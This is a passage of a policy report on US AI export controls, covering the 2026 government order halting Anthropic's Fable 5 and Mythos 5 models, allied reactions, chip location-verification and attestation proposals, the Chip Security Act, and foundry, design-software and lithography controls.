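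A court might have settled some of this after Legion LegalTech, a San Jose software company with Canadian developers in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the order. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes the complaint as calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", though the model in question had been on sale for only three days. Lutnick withdrew the order a week after the suit, which made a ruling on its legality less likely. BIS's November rule on rented computing power did not settle the question either.

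### Did the order bring about the cooperation?

Officials at Commerce, the Treasury and the White House thought Anthropic could have avoided the order by taking their concerns more seriously, according to Fox Business. On this view, officials used the letter to get what they had failed to get through requests. Sacks says the administration first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call included no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

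The timing partly supports the government's view. Within 18 days of the letter, Anthropic had built a new classifier, submitted it for testing and made promises about models it had yet to release. OpenAI's behavior is stronger evidence. On June 26, at officials' request, it limited its new GPT-5.6 to partners whose names it had given to the government, although no public license order applied to it. At the July hearing, Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The alternative, under an executive order of June 2, is a nominally voluntary arrangement in which developers give the government up to 30 days of access before release.

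But Anthropic had already worked with the government on testing for nearly two years, and it says its promises combine that earlier work with new proposals. CAISI could check the new classifier quickly partly because it already knew the models. The order probably sped up the fix and enlarged the promises, while the existing relationship made both possible. Without an agreed record of what officials asked for on June 12, it is hard to say how much each contributed.

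The government can also easily misuse this kind of pressure. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year after the company refused to let its models be used for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the export order. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. These facts don't prove that the order was a punishment, but that is hard to rule out when the government applies an unpublished standard to one company. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, argues that without a shared standard each developer has to bargain with the US government alone, and that a company already in trouble has little room to refuse.

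On the day of the order, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic and the government therefore both accept that the state may sometimes block a model, which is much more agreement than there is about chips.

### Reactions abroad

Allied governments lost access along with everyone else. The order interrupted an evaluation of the models by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had reported progress on a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some at Nvidia and Adobe, asked the administration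 to lift the order.

A European Commission spokesperson said that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Britain and the EU lobbied for exemptions, but *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies* (Chandler, 2026) cites reports that Washington would not exempt Britain. When G7 leaders met Trump and the heads of AI companies in France the following week, they did not discuss the order, according to RUSI.

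Politicians in several countries called the order a "kill switch". Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, quotes French, Finnish and British figures who wanted their countries to depend less on American AI, and a German member of the European Parliament who proposed pooling computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and the UK. The European Commission had already presented a plan to reduce this dependence on June 3, with a target of €422 billion of investment over a decade and no settled way to pay for it. The order can't have caused the plan, because the plan came first, but it gave a vivid example of the dependence the plan was meant to reduce.

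The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download on June 13, and a Japanese lab advertised a model "without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, treat these announcements as the market's response to the order. But Z.ai can't have built its model overnight, so the order can have influenced at most the timing and marketing. Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among its top models in 2026. Nearly all of that growth must have come before June 12. There is little evidence so far that customers left American models because of the order, and a business that wanted to leave would need more than 18 days to do it.

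*Sovereign by necessity?* recommends that allies negotiate guarantees of access, since business and government users had no contractual remedy when they lost access to the models. Such a guarantee would have to bind the developer as well as Washington. The June order was no longer in force when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on September 1. Even so, Anthropic reportedly declined to give the UK institute the model for testing before release, although it gave access to similar American organizations, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

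## Security features built into chips

Nvidia can't switch off a chip it has sold the way Anthropic switched off Fable 5. Several proposals would build features into chips that let Nvidia or BIS check which chip is running, roughly where it is and what kind of work it is doing. Some would also let Nvidia or BIS slow or stop the chip.

### Lighter rules for chips with security features

Few chip buyers want their chips tracked, so designers have little commercial reason to add tracking. The plan on rebuilding.tech by Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, would give them a reason. Under what Burga calls "conditional export controls," BIS would tighten restrictions on ordinary chips but not on chips that are harder to smuggle or misuse.

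The AI Diffusion Rule let a single company in a middle-tier country import about 1,700 H100s a year, then worth about $42.5 million, without a license. Burga expected this allowance to be the rule's weakest point, because a smuggler can set up a shell company within days for a few thousand dollars. Burga's plan for the rule would cut the allowance to 200 chips in countries where diversion seemed likely, such as Malaysia, Singapore and India, but keep it at 1,700 for chips with a new "High Security" certificate.

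To earn the certificate, a company would have to show that the chip has at least one of two features. The first lets the exporter and BIS check regularly, perhaps monthly, that the chip hasn't moved to a forbidden country. The second makes the chip much less useful for certain activities, especially training large models. Either feature would have to resist tampering or reveal it. BIS would approve each chip model once, and could withdraw the certificate if someone found a way around the feature.

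The lower cap would not by itself cost smugglers much. Importing about 14,500 chips, the number that allegedly went to China in the Super Micro case, would take nine shell companies under a cap of 1,700 chips per company and 73 under a cap of 200. The 73 shell companies might cost only a few hundred thousand dollars, a tiny fraction of the chips' value. The lower cap would help because the extra orders and companies would give suppliers and investigators more chances to notice something suspicious.

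Burga cites as precedent a 2016 BIS rule that exempts sensitive data from normal export restrictions if a company encrypts it to a set standard. All the major American cloud companies now offer services that meet the standard. But strong encryption already existed in 2016 and customers wanted it anyway, so encouraging its adoption was easier than encouraging the adoption of tracking would be.

BIS could still use this incentive without the AI Diffusion Rule. For example, it could exempt chips with a proven location check from its November 2026 license requirement for countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, which are on Burga's list of likely diversion points. BIS instead exempted American buyers, which gives designers no reason to change their chips.

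### Measuring distance by delay

The location check that most proposals favor relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. It has four steps:

1. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result.
3. The server checks the signature and records how long the reply took.
4. The server converts the time into a maximum distance.

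Light in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a signal takes 10 milliseconds to reach a chip and return, it has traveled at most about 2,000 kilometers, so the chip is within about 1,000 kilometers of the sender. The chip is probably much closer, because cables don't run in straight lines, and the network equipment and the chip add delays.

How much a fast reply proves about a chip's location depends on where the server is. China's island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so a 10-millisecond reply to a server in Singapore rules out China. For a server in Hanoi, less than 200 kilometers from the Chinese border, the reply would have to arrive in under 2 milliseconds. Even with a server in Singapore, delay can't reliably distinguish a chip in the city from one just across the strait in Malaysia, because the difference is smaller than the normal variation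 in network traffic.

A slow reply is weak evidence of a chip's location. A reply that takes 40 milliseconds to reach Singapore could come from a chip in Shanghai or from a nearby one on a congested network. If there's no reply, the chip may be broken, switched off, in a warehouse, or disconnected by a smuggler. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the method can't detect diversion during shipping, because chips can't reply until someone installs and connects them.

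Missing reports can still be useful evidence. In the Super Micro case, the non-working replicas could not have signed anything. If the sales contract had required the servers to report within a month of delivery, the lack of reports from 2,107 servers would have been a warning that didn't depend on a physical count. Investigators could manage false alarms by looking at buildings rather than single chips. If 1 percent of the 879,868 chips that BIS approved for China were offline on a given day, about 8,800 chips would fail to report. Failures scattered across many sites would probably be ordinary faults, but a whole building of offline chips would justify an inspection.

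An operator who controls the network can add delay, but this only makes the chip look farther away. The more serious risks are that someone uses an unusually fast connection to disguise the chip's location, takes over one of the servers, or extracts a chip's key. Avellar and Grunewald suggest placing many servers near high-risk countries and registering each chip at a particular site, which would make deception harder but not impossible.

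Location checks also can't show who is using a chip. If a Chinese company rented chips in a Malaysian data center, the chips would still pass the checks, so detecting the company's use depends on the data center vetting its customers.

### Identifying chips and reporting on their work

The signature in the location check depends on each chip having a hard-to-copy identity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, by Samar Ansari of the University of Chester, describes how this works on the H100. Nvidia fuses secret keys into the chip during manufacture. When the chip starts up, it checks that its firmware (the basic software that runs the hardware) carries a valid signature. It can then produce a signed report for another processor to verify, a process called attestation.

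A smuggler can print a new serial-number sticker in minutes, but would have to extract a chip's cryptographic key to copy its identity. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest that inspectors check serial numbers first, then power on the chip and use attestation to confirm its identity. Confirming a chip's identity does not show whether it is in the right place, so BIS would also need a record of where each chip is supposed to be.

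Reporting what a chip is being used for is harder. The H100 already has counters that track calculations, memory use, power consumption and data exchanged with other chips. Software can use signals like these to guess what a customer is doing. In tests on data from an MIT computing center, classifiers identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model. Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested such a classifier against customers who disguise their work.

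Even that accuracy would produce many false alarms. Suppose a data center runs 10,000 jobs, 100 of which are training runs, and the classifier is wrong 5 percent of the time in each direction. It would find 95 of the training runs and wrongly flag 495 other jobs. It also couldn't distinguish a permitted training run from a forbidden one, since a model for a weapons laboratory and a customer-service model may look alike from outside. Someone who misused Kimi K3 on three servers would not be training a model, so detecting training runs would not reveal the misuse.

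A stricter approach is to build a meter into the chip that counts calculations and can enforce a limit. Ansari compares three designs:

- **Many small blocks.** Thousands of tiny security circuits each control an essential part of the chip and stop it when an authorized allowance runs out. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors would take up 0.5 percent of an H100's 80 billion transistors. The weakness is that the blocks are exposed all over the chip.
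- **One guard processor.** A separate processor in a tamper-resistant enclosure monitors everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. It is easier to protect but creates a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.
- **Existing counters.** This is the cheapest option, but engineers designed the counters for finding faults, and they offer little protection against an operator who wants to falsify the readings.

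Ansari would use existing counters where cloud companies cooperate, and would use guard processors for international agreements. But the paper cites an estimate that full on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough of the chips in use had it. Even if designers had started in December 2026, the system would not be widespread until between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

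### What engineers have built and tested

Ansari rated 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. A "near-term" mechanism needs engineering but no basic research, and one that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype.

| Feature | Readiness, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* |
|---|---|
| Guessing workloads from power and network data | Usable now where the cloud company cooperates; near-term against deliberate evasion |
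| Location by delay | Near-term in software; requires R&D in tamper-resistant hardware |
| Registry of chips | Near-term |
| Attestation with renewable licenses | Near-term on existing technology; requires R&D to withstand a state |
| Counting calculations on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Remote slowdown or shutdown | Requires R&D; politically speculative |
| Limits on connecting chips together | Speculative in the chip; near-term for outside limits on cluster size |

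Avellar and Grunewald rate locating chips by signal delay as highly effective and non-invasive, but "novel" because nobody yet uses it to enforce export controls. Both papers base their ratings on published research rather than their own tests, but they agree that location checks are much closer to use than any feature that would control what a chip does.

Engineers have demonstrated a simple version of the delay check on H100s. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) calls the method one of the most promising solutions. Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own version, which would time signals to servers that Nvidia runs. Nvidia's version was due to appear first on Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200.

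In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers and could indicate which country the chips are in. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Nvidia wouldn't say whether the technology could prevent smuggling. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that the data center's operator installs the software and can therefore disable or remove it. Fleet Intelligence helps an honest operator show where its chips are, but a dishonest one could decline to use it.

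Nvidia partly addressed this on November 30, 2026. It will now require cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips, known as "neoclouds", to use Fleet Intelligence to prove where their chips are (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*). An operator that removes the software would presumably risk its future supply of chips. The requirement would have covered a company like Megaspeed, but probably not the alleged realty business in the Tampa case, since front companies don't have to present themselves as cloud companies.

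The timing suggests that outside pressure mattered. Nvidia had had the software for about a year before making it mandatory. Faisal (2026) points out in *Nvidia Makes Foreign Neoclouds Track GPUs With Fleet Intelligence* that this change came two weeks after BIS issued its remote access rule and one day before Jensen Huang was due to face questions in Congress. The case is a fairly good example of a company doing useful checks itself, but it is weak evidence that companies would do so without the threat of regulation.

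The most detailed academic design of 2026 is 5G CATS, by Rajaraman and colleagues at Texas A&M University. It would put a 5G radio, a cryptographic circuit and a switch inside the same package as the AI chip. A licensed mobile carrier would run a private 5G base station at each data center, and the chip would answer location checks through it, bypassing the operator's computers, which are a source of delay and tampering.

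A location check has to accept the slowest reply that a correctly located chip is likely to send. Every millisecond of leeway lets someone hide the chip about 100 kilometers farther away, because the signal travels the extra distance both ways. In simulations, the system cut the leeway to 2.60 milliseconds, or about 260 kilometers. It rejected every reply when the extra distance was 300 kilometers each way, whereas a check over ordinary 5G rejected every reply only when the extra distance reached 2,000 kilometers.

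5G CATS is also designed to avoid punishing honest customers. Its threshold rejects about one honest reply in 1,000. An earlier design, PowerCATS, which times signals over power lines, erases the chip's key after a failed check. At the same error rate, about 63 percent of honest chips would lose their keys within 1,000 checks (1 − 0.999^1000). 5G CATS instead gives the chip a short lease each time it passes. The chip stops when the lease runs out and restarts after the next successful check. The system flags a chip only after nine failures in 1,000 checks. If failures are independent, this would happen to an honest chip by chance in about one in a million sets of 1,000 checks.

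These results come from a software simulation, not a physical chip. The simulated base station had no other traffic and served one chip, whereas a real one might serve thousands. Rajaraman and colleagues specified a way to detect fake base stations but didn't simulate it. Since the design needs new chip packages, it is years further from use than a delay check in software. It also requires a carrier independent of the chip's owner, which could be hard to guarantee in a country whose government wants to hide the chips.

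### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. By early December it was close to becoming law as part of the annual National Defense Authorization Act.

On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding the chip bills to the annual defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on December 8. It takes language from the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills, according to Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026). Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that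 the House could vote within days and that the bill includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the tracking requirements have a good chance of becoming law.

The bill became more flexible and slower on its way through the House committee. The table compares the original bill, as given in PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, with the March 2026 version quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). Negotiators softened at least one of the companion bills before December, so the details of this one may also have changed.

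| Requirement | May 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic security | Location verification on exported chips within 180 days | One of several security mechanisms, chosen by Commerce, within one year |
| Reports to BIS of possible diversion or tampering | Within 180 days | Final rule within one year |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Use of stronger mechanisms | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them, within two years of completing the study |

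If Congress enacted the March version in December 2026, the basic requirement would be due by December 2027 and the study by December 2028. Commerce could wait until December 2030 to require anything stronger. It could also act before any of these dates.

Under the March version of the bill, Commerce could choose location signals or periodic inspections. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists a further option, company attestations, in which a company vouches for its chips' location. The bill could therefore take effect without any new chip features. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice, which would give a buyer time to prepare. This objection is serious because replicas were allegedly staged in the Super Micro case.

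Companies disagree about whether location signals are practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." Foster isn't a neutral source, since he co-sponsored the bill, and the representatives put nothing in writing. Nvidia did not respond to MIT Technology Review's questions. Still, the demonstration on H100s and Nvidia's own work on location checks suggest that at least a basic check is feasible.

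Other companies support the bill. In a June 2026 letter, a group of them disputed the claim that it would hurt American sales abroad, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. Supporters say location checks would let American companies sell to countries like Malaysia and Indonesia without worrying that the chips will end up in China. This would be true only if BIS relaxed its license requirements in return, as Burga proposes. If BIS added tracking to the existing rules, exporters would have the costs of both.

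### Security holes, backdoors and cost

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* warns that location verification could make chips less secure in the United States and in allied countries that rely on American technology. Burga replies that a delay check transmits no private data and reveals only an area tens to hundreds of miles wide. The H100 already has the functions this check needs. This answers the concern well for a feature that only reports a location, although any new firmware can contain mistakes.

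Security features that can stop a chip are much harder to justify than those that cannot. One proposal would reduce a chip to 1 percent of its normal performance when its license expired. An intruder who gained control of the licensing system, or an official who made a mistake, could then disable many chips at once. The record of protected areas in ordinary processors is also discouraging, because researchers have repeatedly found ways to break into Intel's.

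Burga argues that defeating the security features would do little harm, because the plan only tightens the rules for chips without them, so BIS would be no worse off than before. That argument doesn't hold for a policy that relaxes export limits because officials trust the location checks, since undetected tampering would then let smugglers obtain more chips than under the old rules.

Foreign governments also have reason to worry that Washington might use remote shutdown deliberately. Ansari expects many states to find it unacceptable for one country to hold that power. The fear is hard to dismiss as theoretical after the June order on Anthropic's models cut off allies along with everyone else. Some researchers suggest requiring several governments to agree before anyone disables a chip, but nobody has worked out the details. A location check gives Washington much less power over customers,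 so allies would probably accept it more readily.

China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security risks in the H20, less than three months after lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, replied in a company blog post in August that Nvidia's chips had no backdoors or kill switches and should not have them. No US law required location tracking in the H20 at the time, and Nvidia did not announce Fleet Intelligence until December.

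People in this dispute use "backdoor" to mean several things. A signed reply to a location check doesn't let anyone read the owner's data or control the chip. Customers could reasonably call a remote shutdown a backdoor, even if the designer documented it openly, because it gives an outsider control. Beijing also had a commercial reason to raise suspicions, and it has continued to limit the H200, which suggests that stronger assurances from Nvidia would not have changed its policy much.

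How much Beijing's distrust matters depends on the aim of American policy. Burga would not relax any rules for China or Russia, because a state has the resources to defeat such features, so Chinese distrust would do little harm to that plan. The March version of the Chip Security Act covers advanced chips exported to any foreign country, including licensed H200s for China. If tracking made Beijing refuse more H200s, that would be a problem for officials who want Chinese developers to depend on American chips, but not for those who want to limit China's computing power.

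Cost is a weak objection to basic location checks. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that firmware development would cost under $1 million and a network of servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Ansari estimates less than $1 million for setup and maintenance over several years. These estimates differ even though both cite the same 2024 study by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne, so the true figure is uncertain, but even $12.5 million would buy only about 360 chips at the price in the EarthMade case. Investigating false alarms and chips that stop reporting could easily cost more than the checks themselves. Special hardware would also cost more, and it might slow the chips down.

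These features do little about chips already smuggled to China. Nvidia could send a firmware update to many chips already in use, because models like the H100 have the necessary keys, but a smuggler has no reason to install it. The problem should shrink as newer chips replace older ones. In the meantime, updates would help BIS identify honest owners quickly, leaving it fewer missing chips to look for.

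## Checks by foundries, toolmakers and design software firms

Nvidia can build a location check into its chips, but Huawei designs its own AI chips and would leave the check out. To hold Huawei back, the United States relies on other companies refusing to make its chips or supply the software and machines needed to make them. The biggest known failure of this approach happened at TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that also makes Nvidia's chips.

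### How TSMC came to make Huawei's chips

Huawei has been under a strict US export ban since 2020, but TSMC made processor dies for it in 2023 and 2024, believing they were for another customer. Sophgo, a Chinese design company, ordered about $500 million worth of wafers (the silicon discs from which a foundry cuts dies) as if for its own products and passed them on to Huawei. In October 2024 TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to study them, found a TSMC die inside Huawei's Ascend processors. John Moolenaar gives this account in an August 2026 letter to BIS from the House Select Committee on China (2026), which takes its figures from SemiAnalysis.

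The dollar value of the case understates its scale. If Huawei got nearly three million dies, it paid about $170 for each. The $510 million of servers in the Super Micro indictment would have held only about 14,500 chips. Huawei's dies were weaker and still needed memory and packaging, but even if each had a tenth of the computing power of an Nvidia chip, three million would match about 300,000 Nvidia chips. One deceptive customer at a foundry can therefore obtain more computing power than a large smuggling ring.

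The law already required TSMC to have a license to supply Huawei, so this was not a failure of purely voluntary checks. But a foundry's duty depended largely on what it knew, and much of that came from the customer. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had told foundries to be suspicious of any chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. BIS explained why that was not enough in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

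A chip with fewer than 50 billion transistors can still exceed the control limits. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors and a TPP of 15,832. At the same ratio, a chip with 50 billion would have a TPP of about 9,900, roughly twice the 4,800 at which the top tier starts. A customer could also order dies just under the 50 billion mark and have another company package them into a more powerful chip. Some contracts forbade the foundry to examine the design file, and a foundry that could read it might still be unable to work out the chip's speed.

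If caught, TSMC risked a penalty that Moolenaar's letter puts at $1 billion, twice the value of the wafers, without giving a source. TSMC has since cut ties with other companies over similar concerns, which suggests it could have checked some customers more closely before an outside firm found the evidence.

### The 2025 rule: controlled until someone shows otherwise

In January 2025 BIS issued a rule requiring foundries and packaging companies to presume that a logic chip (one that processes data rather than storing it) is a controlled data center chip if it is made with a 16/14-nanometer or finer process. The presumption also covers chips with non-planar transistors, which stand up from the silicon. According to the law firm WSGR, a presumed AI chip needs a license for export to any country.

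The foundry or packager can rebut the presumption in three ways, which JD Supra's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* summarizes. The table's last column shows the rules since November 2026 for designers with a location or parent company in China, Russia, Singapore, Malaysia or certain other countries.

| Who vouches for the chip | What they have to show | Designers in the listed countries, since November 2026 |
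|---|---|---|
| An approved or authorized designer | The chip's performance is below the top tier's limits | Still open, if the designer qualifies |
| The foundry, if it packages the chip outside Macau and countries under a US arms embargo | The finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors | Closed |
| A packaging company that BIS has approved | The finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors | Closed |

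Suppose a German company designs a car chip with 12 billion transistors and asks TSMC to make it on a 7-nanometer process. TSMC has to presume that it is an AI chip. If TSMC also packages the chip in Taiwan, it can confirm the transistor count and ship the chip without a license. If the company instead wants the bare dies sent to a packager that BIS has not approved, no one BIS relies on will count the transistors in the finished chip. The company then has to qualify as an approved or authorized designer, or TSMC has to apply for a license.

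BIS chose these tests because companies can verify them without trusting the customer. A foundry always knows which process it used, and it can get the final transistor count from the packager. Counting after packaging also prevents customers from evading the limit by ordering several small dies and joining them later. However, a very efficient AI chip could pass the transistor count and still exceed the performance limit. At the H100's ratio of performance to transistors, a chip with just under 30 billion transistors would have a TPP of about 5,900.

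An approved designer doesn't have to pass the transistor count. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*, the designer instead supplies a data sheet or other attestation about the chip's performance. This kind of promise failed with Sophgo, but BIS accepts it only from companies it trusts. The first list named 33 designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Boeing and the payments company Block, and a second list named 24 packagers. A committee of several agencies decides on additions, considering factors such as a company's ownership and its record of following US export rules. Companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo can't join either list, because BIS thinks they could be pressured to give foundries false information.

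Authorized designers are companies that BIS has not yet vetted but considers low-risk because they are headquartered in Taiwan or certain allied countries and have no parent in an embargoed one. They must give the foundry information about themselves. The foundry forwards this to BIS every quarter, along with the name and quantity of each controlled or presumed-controlled chip it has sold them. The foundry also fills in a questionnaire about each designer, with questions such as whether a freight company is listed as the final destination and whether anybody seems to be paying too much. If the answer to such a question is yes, the foundry must investigate before going ahead.

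These reports go through foundries because very few foundries can make such chips, while many companies design them. This seems efficient. BIS says it wrote the rule in response to companies' requests for more detailed guidance, so industry had some part in replacing a vague duty with a test that a foundry can apply.

The vetting still depends on BIS staff. After April 13, 2026, designers were to keep authorized status only if they applied for approval, and they would lose it 180 days after applying unless BIS had approved them. Days before that date, BIS postponed the change to December 31, partly to give itself more time to process applications, according to its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026). The agency expected the extension to bring in 75 more requests and 20 more approved designers. A company that applies on the last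 day will lose its status at the end of June 2027 unless BIS has approved it by then.

### A year of doubt, then a narrower rule

The foundry rule's worldwide license requirement came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had declined to enforce since May 2025. A foundry could therefore have argued that it no longer needed a license to send unpackaged dies to an unvetted designer outside China. In his letter, Moolenaar asked BIS to rule out that reading, but to the committee's knowledge, TSMC and other foundries had kept following the rule.

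That is some of the best evidence that companies will keep checking customers when the law is unclear. But TSMC had good reasons to be careful, because it faced a possible penalty over Sophgo and BIS might later declare that the requirement had applied all along, as it did in May 2026 for sales to Chinese-owned companies abroad.

The November 2026 rule kept the presumption for foundries and made it harder to rebut. Morrison Foerster point out that the evidence needed now depends on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. A transistor count by the foundry or an approved packager no longer suffices for designers in China, Russia and other countries of concern, or in Singapore and the four other countries that BIS singled out for diversion risk. 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, explains that the rule targets Chinese investors who set up a company in Southeast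 Asia and have a Korean or Taiwanese foundry make AI chips in pieces that stay below the limit.

This will make it harder for honest designers in those countries to get chips made. If a startup in Singapore had designed the 12-billion-transistor car chip, TSMC's own transistor count would have been enough until November. Singapore isn't in the country groups whose companies can be authorized designers under the 2025 criteria, so now either the startup must be on the approved list or TSMC needs a license. A Chinese designer can't get on that list, so if BIS keeps the 2025 criteria, TSMC would need a license to supply it with any chip at this level, even one far too weak to train an AI model.

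BIS says the change gives the government "critical oversight" of these companies. BIS has taken back a decision it had left to foundries for less than two years. The Korean article says small and medium-sized designers were the main users of the transistor count, and that Samsung and Korean packaging companies could lose business. The rule took effect only on November 19, so the losses are still only predicted.

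### Design software

Chip designers need specialized software long before they need a foundry. In late May 2025, BIS told the three leading suppliers, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, that they needed licenses to sell this software to China. BIS withdrew the requirement in early July as part of a trade deal. By then, Synopsys had suspended its financial forecasts for the quarter and the year. In September, it partly blamed the restrictions for weak results, saying they had disrupted the start of new chip designs in China.

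A complex chip usually takes more than a year to design, so a ban of about five weeks can't have affected Chinese AI chips much. The push it gave Chinese software makers probably mattered more.

Even a permanent ban would take effect slowly because suppliers can't take back the copies that customers already have. A supplier can usually refuse to renew the software key, a code the program needs to run, and stop sending updates. The Bureau of Industry and Security clarified its controls on these keys in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). A customer with a long-lasting key can keep working until it expires, and one with a pirated copy may not need a key. Old versions become less useful as factories adopt new processes, but a Chinese designer that uses a Chinese factory on an older process can keep using them for years.

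Software suppliers know their customers well because they install the programs, train engineers and answer questions, but that knowledge doesn't necessarily reach the government. In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million for selling design tools to a Chinese military university on the Entity List. The university had bought them under another name. Some employees of Cadence's Chinese subsidiary knew this but hid it from the company's compliance staff, so asking software firms to check their customers would have added little in this case.

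### Why lithography gives the most control

Only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts and costs $150 million to $400 million, according to Fedasiuk and Torres of the American Enterprise Institute. ASML sold 48 of its newest EUV systems in 2025. A single official could keep track of that many machines, but not of hundreds of thousands of AI chips.

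The Dutch government has kept extreme ultraviolet machines out of China since 2019, which is probably the most successful control in the supply chain. China has instead bought the next most advanced type, immersion machines, which shine deep ultraviolet light through a layer of water. These can't print the finest patterns in a single exposure, but a factory can expose the same layer two to four times with slightly different patterns. China's leading foundry, SMIC, was making 7-nanometer chips this way by 2022. Fedasiuk and Torres cite estimates that SMIC's 5-nanometer process, which uses the same method, costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's and that as few as 20 percent of the chips work.

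Chinese buyers took 70 percent of ASML's immersion sales in 2024, or about 90 of the 129 machines shipped, for an estimated $5 billion to $7 billion. Most of these sales were legal. In January 2023 the United States, Japan and the Netherlands had reportedly agreed informally to restrict advanced chipmaking tools, but they never published the terms. Japan extended its controls to a broader range of equipment. The Dutch started requiring licenses for advanced immersion machines but did not complete their controls until September 2024. That was about two years after the first American controls, and Chinese factories used the time to stock up.

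Fedasiuk and Torres calculate that each machine could make 2.4 million passes over a wafer a year if it never stopped. A 7-nanometer chip needs more than 80 printing steps, some of them repeated. At roughly 100 passes per wafer, 90 machines could print about two million wafers a year, somewhat fewer than the "several million" in the study.

That is far more than Huawei needs. Even if the machines ran at a tenth of their theoretical rate and each wafer yielded only ten good dies, they could make two million dies a year, and Huawei's reported target for 2026 is 1.6 million. Factories also need the machines for phones and other products, and each wafer goes through many other tools. But the calculation suggests that lithography machines are no longer Huawei's main constraint, which fits Epoch AI's finding that high-bandwidth memory is the tighter constraint in 2026. A ban on further sales would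 mainly stop China from expanding production later.

A ban on servicing would work faster. Immersion machines need specialized maintenance about every six months, and ASML often does it at the customer's factory. This gives ASML leverage over its Chinese customers that Nvidia and Synopsys lack, because chips and software can run for years without their maker's help. Fedasiuk and Torres want the US government to work with the Dutch to end servicing of any machine that can make near-frontier chips. If the Dutch refuse, they suggest that the US apply the foreign direct product rule, since ASML's light sources come from Cymer in California.

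Ending those visits would have drawbacks that the study doesn't discuss. ASML's engineers can see which machines a factory has modified and how heavily it uses them. That information would be lost if the visits stopped, because American inspectors are unlikely to get the same kind of access. Chinese engineers would also have a stronger reason to learn to maintain the machines themselves.

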